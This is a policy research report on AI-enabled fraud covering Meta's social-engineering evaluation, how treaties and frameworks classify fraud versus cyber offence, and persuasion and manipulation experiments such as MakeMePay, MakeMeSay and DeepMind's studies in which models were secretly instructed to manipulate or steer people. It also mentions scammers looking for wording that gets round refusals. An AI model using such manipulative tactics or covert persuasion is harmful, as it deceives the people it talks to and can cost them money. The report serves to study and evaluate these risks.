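### How Meta tests for fraud

Under Meta's framework, a model stays at moderate risk or lower for hacking if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking exercises in every category, with ten attempts at each. A model that reaches 75% in any category must face harder tests, such as breaking into a realistic corporate network without setting off an alarm. For fraud, Meta commits to a procedure rather than a number. It works with outside experts to find the bottlenecks that limit scammers today, then builds a test and sets a threshold for each ability that could remove one.

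Meta first reported on this procedure in April 2026, when it assessed its model Muse Spark. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the company Charlemagne Labs analysed the costs and operations of major types of scam, including spear phishing and pig butchering. It concluded that AI could help scammers most with tasks other than social engineering, such as automated hacking and research on targets.

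Charlemagne Labs also built a test of social engineering itself. The model plays an attacker who tries to get a victim to click a link, install software or do something similar. A second AI model plays the victim, with secret instructions to be sceptical. The test has 852 scenarios, which combine different kinds of scam, victim and requested action. Another AI judge then gives marks from 0 to 100 for how believable the attacker was (b), how consistent the story was (c) and how long the attacker remained plausible (t). The score is their geometric mean:

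score = (b × c × t)^(1/3)

A low mark on one dimension pulls the overall score down. An attacker who got 80 for believability, 80 for consistency, and 40 for staying plausible in only two of the five permitted turns would score about 63 overall.

Muse Spark scored 57.3. The four publicly downloadable models that Meta tested for comparison scored between 41.2 (DeepSeek V3) and 54.0 (Kimi K2.5). Meta judged Muse Spark's advantage too small to produce the step change in scamming that its threshold requires, and rated Muse Spark's overall cyber risk as moderate.

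The ranking is less certain than it looks from the scores. A technical limit cut off half of Kimi K2.5's responses, and the comparison models faced an older version of the AI that played the victim and the judge. More importantly, a five-turn conversation is a poor imitation of a scam that lasts for weeks, and a model that stays plausible to a sceptical AI may not be able to get a person to pay. The test also leaves out money laundering and managing large numbers of accounts, the two abilities that Meta's framework highlights for fraud. This is Meta's only test built specifically for scams, and it measures social engineering, which Meta acknowledges may not be the main bottleneck.

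Without safeguards, Muse Spark complied with 68.8% of the requests to act as a social engineer. In Meta's chatbot, which adds further filters, it complied with at most 0.4%. But these requests asked the model to play the attacker from the start, whereas most messages in a romance scam look innocent.

Among the comparison models, DeepSeek V3 complied with 100% of requests and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 98.8%. Jackson and colleagues found that neither developer had published a safety framework by January 2026. Meta's threshold therefore does nothing to stop a scammer who downloads a model from either developer.

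Meta's next report, the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), covers a system that runs several copies of Muse Spark together. Meta tested the system in June 2026 with its safeguards switched on. It refused every social engineering prompt, so Meta could not score its social engineering capability. For hacking, Meta ran a separate comparison to check that the new system was no stronger than the old one, but it reported no such check for social engineering.

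Meta's cybersecurity rating changed in July, when its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) concluded that the updated model might be high risk without safeguards. The likely reason is improved hacking ability, since the model's score on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, rose from 65.4% to 92.9%. But the report's summary gives a single rating for all of cybersecurity and doesn't identify which outcome led to it, so it doesn't show whether the risk of fraud also increased.

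These results do not cover Meta's newest models, Muse Wonder and Wonder Full, which it released in October 2026. *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Meta built them to keep track of context, recover from mistakes and work on longer tasks. These abilities are close to those that Meta's 2025 framework linked to automated scams.

### Fraud and intrusion in one category

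The main advantage of Meta's approach is that it sets a threshold for fraud at all. Meta has to look for ways a model could help scammers, and would have to add safeguards before release if the model got a high rating. The tests so far are weak, but outsiders can criticise them because Meta has committed to testing and publishes the results.

Some evidence also supports treating fraud and intrusion together. If Charlemagne Labs is right that automated hacking and reconnaissance would help scammers most, the same tests can inform assessments of both. This argument is more convincing for spear phishing, which often leads to a break-in, than for pig butchering, which doesn't require one.

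Defences against intrusions and scams have less in common. Companies protect themselves against intrusions by fixing software and watching their networks, while measures against scams include closing accounts and making arrests. Meta (2026) reported in March that it had disabled over 150,000 accounts linked to scam centres in a joint operation with police forces, which also led to 21 arrests in Thailand. Meta suggests in its framework that defenders get special access to a model that becomes dangerously good at cyber tasks. Its examples of defenders are software providers, open-source projects and security services, but not banks, which can stop payments to scammers.

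An intruder usually attacks an organisation, which may have security staff, whereas many scam victims are individuals who must judge a message alone. Tests of fraud therefore need realistic people and long interactions more than vulnerable software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built tests of this kind with advice from police, covering romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The tasks follow the steps of a real crime, and AISI varies the criminal's technical skill. *A multi-turn framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime scenarios*, by Mai, Gausen and colleagues, describes the work, which AISI lists under "Societal Resilience".

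Meta separates cyber attacks from fraud in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). One section covers security in the age of AI, including attempts to misuse Meta's chatbot for cyber attacks, and another covers fraud and scams.

These differences matter less in Meta's framework than they would in one based on hacking skill. Meta defines a risk domain as only a thematic grouping of outcomes and applies its thresholds to each threat scenario, so a model could be high risk for fraud even if it can't hack anything. The grouping causes a problem mainly when Meta combines the results into one cyber rating. Meta could solve this by publishing a separate rating for each outcome, without moving fraud to another category.

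## How do governments and international bodies classify AI-enabled fraud?

Most public schemes that cover fraud classify it separately from cyber attacks. Their treatment of phishing varies more, with some listing it alongside malware and others alongside fake images or propaganda. Some schemes are treaties or help companies comply with binding law, while others only describe risks, so the same term can have very different consequences depending on the scheme.

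### Fraud in the cybercrime treaties

Criminal lawyers faced this question long before generative AI. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, which states began signing in Budapest in 2001, requires its members to outlaw certain acts and help each other investigate them. The first group of offences, those against the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer data and systems, begins with illegal access. Computer-related fraud is in a second group, with computer-related forgery.

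The Budapest Convention defines computer-related fraud more narrowly than the name suggests. The fraudster must cause a loss of property by entering, altering, deleting or suppressing computer data, or by interfering with how a computer system works. The standard case is someone who manipulates a bank's records to move money. The Arup fraud fits this definition awkwardly because the employee entered valid payment orders himself. A prosecutor could argue that sending a fake video counts as entering data, but would probably find it simpler to charge ordinary fraud.

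The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, removes most of this difficulty. Its article on theft and fraud repeats the two methods in the Budapest Convention and adds a third: using a computer system to deceive someone about the facts so that they do something they otherwise would not. The Arup fraud and the Hong Kong romance scam both fit that description. The Marks & Spencer intrusion would count as illegal access under either treaty. Both treaties define illegal access as access without right, although a state may also require that the intruder got past security measures.

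The treaties therefore cover fraud and intrusion together but define them as separate offenses. Covering both is weak support for calling fraud cyber offense, because the Budapest Convention also covers child sexual abuse material and copyright infringement. These crimes are alike in that police need electronic evidence, often from another country, to solve them.

### Phishing as a cyber attack in American and Chinese schemes

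President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI defined offensive cyber ability in technical terms. It required companies to report their safety tests of certain powerful models to the government. One of the abilities that could bring a model under the order was enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations through automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A model that was very good at deceiving help desk staff but could not find software flaws would not have met this part of the definition. The order addressed fraud separately, by encouraging regulators to use their existing powers to protect consumers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

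While the order was in force, NIST wrote a guide under it that includes phishing among the risks of generative AI. The guide, a "profile" for generative AI titled *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), lists twelve risks. The ninth, information security, covers lower barriers to offensive cyber capabilities, including through automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities "to ease hacking, malware, phishing" and other attacks. This wording is odd because phishers rarely need a software flaw, but NIST's longer description of the risk also names phishing, alongside hacking and malware, as a cybersecurity attack that AI may strengthen.

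NIST puts impersonation under a different risk, information integrity, which mostly covers false information and propaganda. Its description of that risk mentions "fraudulent content intended to impersonate others". The email that began the Arup fraud would therefore be a security risk, while the deepfake executive in the video conference would be an integrity risk. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Says Risk Management is Central to Generative AI Adoption*, Autio, a contributor to the profile, says its risks were carefully separated to avoid overlap, though many are interrelated. Separating them is hard when one criminal uses both methods on the same victim, as in the Arup fraud.

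Two other NIST documents, both drafts, set different boundaries. One, on the misuse of foundation models (large general-purpose models), covers harm to public safety and national security. Its opening examples are weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber attacks and sexual abuse imagery, and they don't include fraud. The other, the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), helps organisations manage their own cybersecurity. The National Law Review's account of it mentions attackers who use AI "to scale phishing and create deepfakes". This is reasonable for a company's security staff, who have to prepare for a fake video call whether the caller wants a password or a payment.

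China's cybersecurity standards committee published the first edition of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. The framework lists phishing emails and social engineering among the ways to misuse AI for cyber attacks, along with finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords and writing malicious code. A separate entry covers the use of AI in traditional crime, such as gambling and drugs. Phishing for a password clearly belongs under cyber attacks, while a romance scam fits better under traditional crime.

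Version 2.0, from September 2025, sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those that arise from its use, and wider effects on society. Fraud and hacking both fall into the second category, so the top-level categories do not separate them.

### Fraud as a kind of criminal content

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts writes for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has changed how it classifies social engineering. Its preliminary edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), gave social engineering attacks as an example of cyber operations that AI can automate and scale.

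The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), moved most of this subject to a section on harm to individuals through fake content. That section covers cloned voices, phishing for money or information, and fake content that tricks system administrators into revealing passwords, which it describes as a step towards identity theft. The section on cyber offence still lists phishing as a typical way for an attacker to gain initial access.

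The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates the subjects more sharply and now places fraud in a section on AI-generated content and criminal activity. The next section, on influence and manipulation, covers criminals who use social engineering to obtain money or sensitive information. It also reproduces a phishing email from Heiding and colleagues' 2024 experiment as an example of persuasive content. A caption in the section on cyberattacks excludes phishing and other "purely social-engineering attack vectors" from that section's scope.

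The table above this caption nevertheless includes phishing for comparison. The experts judged that AI was "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025. They thought its contribution was limited in the theft of data and login details, and probably secondary to other factors in the development of attacks. The clearest sign of AI's effect in the cyber section therefore concerns something the section excludes. A minister who read only the part about cyberattacks could easily underestimate how much AI already helps intruders.

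The word "purely" means that mixed attacks can still count as cyberattacks. The Marks & Spencer intrusion would count because it involved much more than social engineering. The report also warns that its categories overlap, and its classification of a risk does not require developers to test anything.

An academic database gives fraud a clearer place. For *The AI risk repository* (2024), Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, most of them at MIT or the University of Queensland, collected 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 documents and sorted them into 24 subdomains. Three of these concern people who misuse AI to deceive or attack others:

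- 4.1 covers disinformation, surveillance and influence on a large scale, with the aim of manipulating politics, public opinion or behaviour.
- 4.2 covers cyberattacks and weapons. Its example of a cyber weapon is "cheaper, more effective malware".
- 4.3 covers fraud, scams and targeted manipulation for personal advantage, such as impersonating someone "for illegitimate financial benefit".

The Arup fraud and the romance ring both belong in subdomain 4.3. Deception used to gain access is harder to place, because an email that tricks an employee into revealing a password is targeted manipulation, but its purpose may be a cyberattack. Slattery and colleagues accept that a risk can span several subdomains, yet they file each risk only under the most relevant one. A single reviewer usually chose the subdomain, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outsiders would make the same choice.

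Such groupings can affect priorities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later survey, asked 272 experts to rate the same 24 risks over the next five years. The category that combined cyberattacks with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons ranked among the five most severe, and fraud did not. Because the category was combined, the ranking doesn't show how severe the experts considered cyberattacks alone. If the repository had put spear phishing used to gain access in its own subdomain, the experts might well have rated it closer to fraud.

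The experts gave all 24 risks, including fraud, more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, even if governments and companies take practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues describe these figures as summaries of the beliefs of experts, who could picture quite different routes to the same level of harm.

The British government also distinguishes fraud from cyber attacks. When it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it listed cyber attacks as one danger and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse as another. It also announced a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. The institute files its tests of romance scams and executive impersonation under societal resilience, which fits this distinction.

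### The EU's definitions of cyber offence and harmful manipulation

The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more practical force than any of these lists. Companies sign it voluntarily, but it gives them a way to comply with binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The relevant part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, dates from July 2025 and applies to the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

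Every signatory must assess four named "systemic" risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Deception could fall under either of the last two.

| | Cyber offence | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the model enables | "Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" | "The strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" |
| Target | Includes critical systems, such as infrastructure | "Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" |
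| Methods named | Automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, attack scaling | Persuasion, deception, personalised targeting |
| What raises the risk | Much lower barriers for attackers, or much greater potential impact | Much greater ability in these methods, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence |
| Wider harm named | None | Damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights |

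Neither definition mentions phishing, scams or fraud. The drafters knew about phishing, since elsewhere in the chapter signatories promise to filter suspicious emails to protect their own networks. The Code therefore treats phishing as a security problem when it targets an AI company, but leaves open how to classify phishing emails written by the company's model.

The definitions describe what a model could make possible, so no single incident can meet them. A fairer test is whether the danger would fit the definitions if a model let many criminals repeat one of the three cases.

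A model that let unskilled criminals repeat the Marks & Spencer attack on hundreds of companies would fit cyber offence fairly well, because it would lower the barriers to entry and help attackers operate at scale. It is doubtful whether such attacks count as "sophisticated", since impersonation is an old trick, but the whole operation also includes moving through a network and disabling systems. Harmful manipulation fits less well, because the people who let intruders in are usually ordinary staff and the damage comes from what happens after the deception.

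Repeating the Arup fraud would not be cyber offence on any natural reading, because the fraudsters did not break into anything. It has more in common with harmful manipulation, because the fraudsters used deception and personalised targeting, and the employee did not detect the fakes during the meeting. The conference was a recording, but that matters little under the EU's definition, which treats conversations over several turns as a particular concern but does not require them. Google DeepMind's threshold does require interaction with the model.

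The main obstacle to including such frauds is whom they target. An employee who can transfer HK$200 million makes high-stakes decisions in the ordinary sense, but the reference to democratic processes suggests that the drafters had people such as ministers and judges in mind. One could also argue that thousands of finance employees across Europe make up a large population. Even so, a company that wanted to exclude these frauds could make a reasonable case.

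The romance ring is the best match for harmful manipulation. Its members deceived many people, using a persona tailored to each victim. A model that automated this work for criminals across Europe would let them target a large population by every method in the definition. The ring did not damage democracy, but the definition says only that manipulative abilities "could" undermine democracy and fundamental rights. Those rights include the right to property under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The definition also mentions exploitation based on protected characteristics, which would describe a scam that targets older people because of their age.

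A literal reading therefore puts mass romance scams under harmful manipulation, though the drafters may not have had them in mind. Signatories can still read the definition more narrowly, and the examples of manipulation in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are all political. In cases of doubt, signatories have agreed to interpret the definitions in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is. The case for including scams is therefore stronger if AI makes losses much larger than if it mostly saves scammers work.

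The classification matters because a signatory must define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the requirement to define them.

### The duty to look for further systemic risks

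A risk that fits none of the four definitions can still come under the Code. Signatories must also list other risks their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The European Commission's examples include risks to economic security and privacy, and risks from illegal or false content. Large-scale fraud could reasonably be listed under several of these headings.

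The company then has to decide whether a risk on the list is systemic. To qualify, the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale.

Fraud can probably meet the last two, since losses are already large and one scammer can reach thousands of people. The first is harder to meet, because small open models wrote fairly good spear phishing on the researchers' own hardware in the German university experiment, so a company could argue that the danger isn't specific to its most advanced model. The case would be much stronger for a system that ran romance scams from the first message to the laundering of the money, because criminals still need people for parts of that work.

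Other characteristics count in favour but are not essential. They include harm that is very hard to reverse, as when a victim has sent cryptocurrency abroad, and the potential for a few people to cause disproportionate damage. The Code also lists sources of risk for companies to consider, including the ability to "manipulate, persuade, or deceive", to operate autonomously, and to work with sound and video as well as text.

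If a company finds that fraud is a systemic risk, it must analyse that risk, test the model, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, just as it would for cyber offence. The only concession is that, for risks outside the four, the company may use another standard of acceptability if capability tiers are unsuitable.

The weakness of this duty is that the company makes the first judgment itself. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, would make that judgment easier to check. Under the template, the developer explains in its published model documentation which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. One version also calls for tiers for every risk the developer selects.

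The same template shows how a test based on a broad definition can leave out deception. METR's sample tier for cyber offence is a model that succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. Such a test would not show whether the model can fool a help desk. METR notes that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and that developers can choose others.

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the Code, could press the issue without changing any definition, because signatories have to take account of relevant information it sends them. Evidence from actual use may also help. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office discussed how such evidence could support assessments of systemic risk at a July meeting with signatories. This evidence would be useful for assessing romance scams, since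 their individual messages often look innocent.

Other EU rules still apply to fraud, even though the Code leaves it out of its four named risks. The AI Act has separate labelling rules for deepfakes, and other laws deal with payments and consumer protection.

### Why the schemes differ

Governments and international bodies classify AI-enabled fraud for different purposes. The treaties define each crime by what the offender did and the result, because police need to know which offence to charge. The offence is the same whether the offender used a frontier model or a cheap voice-cloning app.

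MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has a list of twelve hazards for deciding which requests a consumer chatbot should refuse. The list puts fraud and hacking in the same category, non-violent crimes, along with offences such as burglary and drug dealing. Testers don't need to decide whether phishing is a cyber attack, because the chatbot should refuse to help with it either way.

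The EU Code and the 2023 American order focus on a small number of very capable models. Both look for severe harms that weaker models could not cause, so they give more weight to the discovery of new software flaws than to scams that criminals already run. California and New York also limit their frontier AI laws to catastrophic risks, which they define by deaths and damage.

This limits how much a developer can learn from the wider set of schemes. NIST's decision to list phishing under information security is good evidence that security staff see it as part of their work, but little evidence on whether phishing deserves a capability threshold. The Code and the order are much closer in purpose to a frontier safety framework, and neither singles out fraud as a danger of advanced models.

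| Scheme | Main use | Deception for access | Deception for payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest convention, 2001 | Criminal law | Illegal access, once the intruder gets in | Computer-related fraud only if someone manipulates data or a system |
| UN cybercrime convention, 2024 | Criminal law | Illegal access, once the intruder gets in | Fraud, including deception through a computer system |
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked) | Oversight of very capable models | Outside the technical definition of offensive cyber | Consumer protection |
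| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | Risk management by organisations | Information security, which names phishing | Split between information security and information integrity |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 wording | National guidance | Misuse for cyber attacks | Unclear, probably misuse for traditional crime |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Advice to governments | Cyberattacks if an intrusion follows; otherwise criminal content or manipulation | Criminal content, with some overlap with manipulation |
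| *The AI risk repository* | Research and risk inventories | Unclear, either cyberattacks or fraud | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government research and testing | Not specified | Criminal misuse, separate from cyber attacks |
| MLCommons hazard list | Chatbot safety tests | Non-violent crimes | Non-violent crimes |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Duties for the most advanced models | Cyber offence, if part of large and sophisticated attacks | Harmful manipulation for mass scams; unclear for cases like Arup; possibly a further systemic risk |

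## Is deceiving one person the same hazard as persuading a population?

Experiments so far suggest that a model's skill at changing political opinions is a poor predictor of its skill at fraud. Scammers and propagandists both use words to get people to act as they want, but they need different things from their targets. Some policies nevertheless group the two. OpenAI's former persuasion category covered both large-scale scams and biased elections, and mass romance scams would fit the EU's definition of harmful manipulation.

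### How the two differ

A scam usually depends on a false identity. The Arup employee paid because he believed his finance chief was asking, and he would not have paid a stranger who made the same request. Propagandists use fake accounts too, but they often don't need them, because a political argument can work even when the audience knows who is making it.

The need for a false identity also limits how much AI helps, because an AI posing as a person in a text chat has to write at roughly human speed and length. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study for Britain's AISI and several universities, compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. On British policy questions, AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters did. But the AI's replies averaged 294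 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to a human pace and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching fell from 4.1 points to zero.

A chatbot that poses as a finance chief or a lonely woman would probably lose much of this advantage because it has to write at a human pace, while one that poses as a bank's automated assistant doesn't have to slow down. In the romance experiment by Gressel and colleagues, one volunteer asked her partner whether he was using AI to answer, and believed him when he said he was typing between work projects.

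The fraudster also needs the victim's belief to last only until the money has gone, whereas a campaign needs people to hold their new opinion until polling day. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed their participants again, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That decline would ruin most election campaigns, but it makes no difference to a scammer who has already received the payment. Romance scammers have to maintain a belief for weeks, but they can reinforce it every day.

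Fraud victims can usually find out what happened, as the Arup employee did, but someone whose view of a policy has shifted may have nothing to find out and may be happy with the new view. Researchers can detect the shift only by comparing large groups.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden and open persuasion among 3,160 American voters who used a chatbot for everyday tasks. For some of them, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

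If the one-point effect is real and ten million people use such a chatbot, it would change 100,000 votes, and no voter could tell that theirs was one of them. A scam that deceived one in 10,000 of the same people would have 1,000 victims, most of whom could find the payment on a bank statement.

The chatbot in this experiment had difficulty bringing up basic income. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about economics, 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. Scammers don't have this problem because they contact people themselves and choose the subject, though they do have to get a reply.

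The defences differ as well. A bank can delay a payment, and a company can require staff to call back on a known number. *SCRIPTMIND*, a system for detecting scam calls, warns people during the call by predicting what the caller will say next. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) reports that these warnings raised suspicion more than a single alert did, although the participants already knew they might hear a scam. These measures don't help against an argument from a known sender, where the usual defences are counterarguments, fact-checking and rules on political campaigning.

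Labelling AI content could expose an impostor like the one in the Arup fraud. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which an AI label did not make arguments less persuasive.

Developers also have more freedom to make a model refuse to help with fraud than with persuasion. Posing as someone's bank to empty their account is never legitimate, but charities, health services and political parties have good reasons to want persuasive text.

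### OpenAI's tests with simulated victims

OpenAI tested persuasion with two games between AI models. In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from another, which is told it has just received $100. This resembles a crude scam. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword without the other detecting that aim. This measures covert steering of a conversation, and nobody loses anything by saying the word.

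Sherwood News' *How risky are OpenAI's new o1 models* reported that o1 got money in about 25% of MakeMePay games before OpenAI added safeguards and about 11% afterwards. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites a later OpenAI result of up to 57%.

OpenAI's ratings show that persuasion and hacking ability can diverge. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* rated the model medium for persuasion and low for cybersecurity. OpenAI (2025) gave GPT-4.5 the same two ratings in its 27 February system card, less than two months before the company dropped the persuasion category. The cyber tests for GPT-4.5 were hacking exercises, and the model solved 53% of those at high-school level and 2% of those at professional level.

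The safeguards for GPT-4.5 show a drawback of rating fraud and propaganda together. OpenAI listed safety training for political persuasion, along with investigations of influence operations, extremism and improper political activity, but no persuasion safeguard specifically for fraud. A model's persuasion rating could therefore have risen because it played a con artist well, and OpenAI's response would have been mainly about politics.

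OpenAI's framework has not required either game since April 2025. Outsiders can still run them because the code is public, but interest in MakeMeSay seems to have faded. TakeoverBench's *Persuasion & manipulation* page, which tracks dangerous abilities, shows a score of 60% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and then no new result for 13 months.

A more basic weakness of both games is that the victim is a model. Fan and colleagues ran MakeMePay on people, with GPT-4o as the con artist, and 32.4% of the participants without special training agreed to pay. The group was small, and everyone knew the payments were simulated. Even so, people seem harder to con than the model victim in OpenAI's best result. They were also far less willing to pay the con artist, which gave no particular reason for wanting the money, than to donate to a charity at an AI's request. Real scammers nearly always give a reason, so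 the test may underestimate how persuasive they are.

Models also differ from people in what persuades them. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared the arguments that changed people's minds with those that changed models' minds and found only slight agreement (a kappa of 0.08 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. A model simulating a victim might therefore resist a fake call from a sister in trouble that would fool many people.

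### Google DeepMind's experiments with people

Google DeepMind tests manipulation on human participants. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reports nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

In the finance studies, participants first divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. About a third then read cards that favoured one fund. The rest chatted for at least five turns with the model, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds. In half of these chats, the model was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency or appeals to fear, while in the other half it was instructed not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. Participants then divided the sum again and decided whether to stake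 a real bonus of about a dollar on their plan. The policy and health studies worked in much the same way, with petitions, donations and food supplements.

The table shows odds ratios for the model with manipulative instructions compared with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
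|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the side the model promoted | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| Became much surer of a view the model shared | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04* |
| Agreed in principle to act, such as by signing a petition | 1.34 | 1.20* | 1.07* |
| Committed money | 1.25* | 1.52 | 1.16* |

The model did best in finance, the subject closest to an investment scam. Of the participants who began by preferring the other fund, 65% switched to the one the model promoted, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The difference was smaller for staking money, with 62% staking some of their bonus after talking to the model and 52% after reading cards.

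These results are of little help in estimating how many people would send money to a criminal. The participants believed they were testing an investment platform, and both funds looked legitimate. They staked the bonus on their own plan, whichever fund it favoured, so some may simply have felt more confident after a conversation. The study also had no human persuaders, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from AI and how much from having someone to talk to.

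When the model was told to manipulate people, it used manipulative tactics more often but wasn't much more persuasive. In the policy studies, 30.3% of its messages contained such a tactic with those instructions and 8.8% without them, but the two versions changed about as many minds. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. This could mean that fear works badly in a policy discussion, or that the model turned to it when someone was already resisting. Neither explanation is much reason to expect fear to fail in a scam, where a frightened victim may have only minutes to decide.

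Akbulut and colleagues define deception as a special case of manipulation, so scams fall within their concept. But their tests leave out most of what scammers do. The tests used only text, did not cover romance, and did not look at models as tools for producing deceptive material. King (2026) writes in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind will next study audio, video, images and AI agents.

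### Do persuasion scores predict success at scams?

Nobody appears to have tested the same models on both political persuasion and a realistic scam with human victims. The nearest evidence mostly suggests that a model's scores on the two would not match well.

Changing opinions and getting people to act seem to need different methods. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt et al., 2026), another AISI project, reports two experiments in which AI models talked to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the combinations of model and method that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight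 strategies in the second. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinion but the worst of the eight strategies at getting them to sign.

A scammer also wants people to act, so testing models only on how they change opinions could easily misidentify the most dangerous one. The evidence is limited, because a correlation over eight or 15 data points can miss a moderate link. The gain in signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause, whereas fraud victims don't start out wanting to send a stranger money.

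Tests of persuasion also agree poorly with each other. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ranked the same 15 models with nine automated tests. Among the eight tests that gave stable results, the average correlation between rankings was 0.25. The correlation was moderate (0.56) among the five tests of honest argument and close to zero (0.03) among the three tests of manipulation, which include MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

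Part of the reason is that some models refuse. Claude Fable 5.1 was one of the two best models on four of the five tests of honest argument and one of the two worst on all three tests of manipulation. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every game of MakeMePay, and each refusal scored zero. A model that would be good at manipulation can therefore score low because it is unwilling to do it. In the third manipulation test, where models were asked to argue for a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim instead 64% of the time. When it argued for the claim, it convinced the simulated reader in 91% of cases, compared with 63% for the median model.

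For fraud, a model's ability and its refusal rate both matter. Scammers look for wording that gets around refusals, though a plain request may be enough. In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), ten models ran a small advance-fee scam on simulated buyers when asked plainly, and 61% of the conversations ended in payment. Dementaviciute and colleagues point out that developers can measure ability separately by testing a model before its final safety training.

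The best evidence for a link comes from charity fundraising. In the last of the experiments that compared AI with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by about 21 pence per person, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by about 7 pence. So a model that beats experts at argument can also beat them at getting money from strangers. But the sums were tiny, and the charity was real and well known. The researchers also gave the model a strategy designed for donations, not the one that worked best on opinions.

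All of this concerns how models or methods rank at a given time. General progress in AI could still improve political persuasion and fraud together. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no overall difference between AI and human persuaders, whereas the 2026 experiments found a clear AI advantage in live conversation. A developer that sees a large jump in a model's persuasion scores has a good reason to test its ability to commit fraud, even if the developer can't predict the result from those scores.

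### One category or two?

The case for putting fraud and mass persuasion in a single category is that they rely on overlapping abilities. Con artists and campaigners both benefit from tailoring a message to its reader and building rapport, and both have had to pay people to hold conversations. For this reason, Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams and disinformation together as activities that cheap, persuasive AI would make easier. Experiments with thousands of people are also expensive, so it makes sense for research on fraud and research on mass persuasion to share them.

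However, deceiving one person and persuading a population overlap less than they seem to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants. Extra training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and better instructions by up to 27%, while tailoring messages to the individual mattered less. In the German phishing experiment, personal details accounted for most of the gain from AI. Such details make a false sender believable, which isn't necessary for a political argument to persuade.

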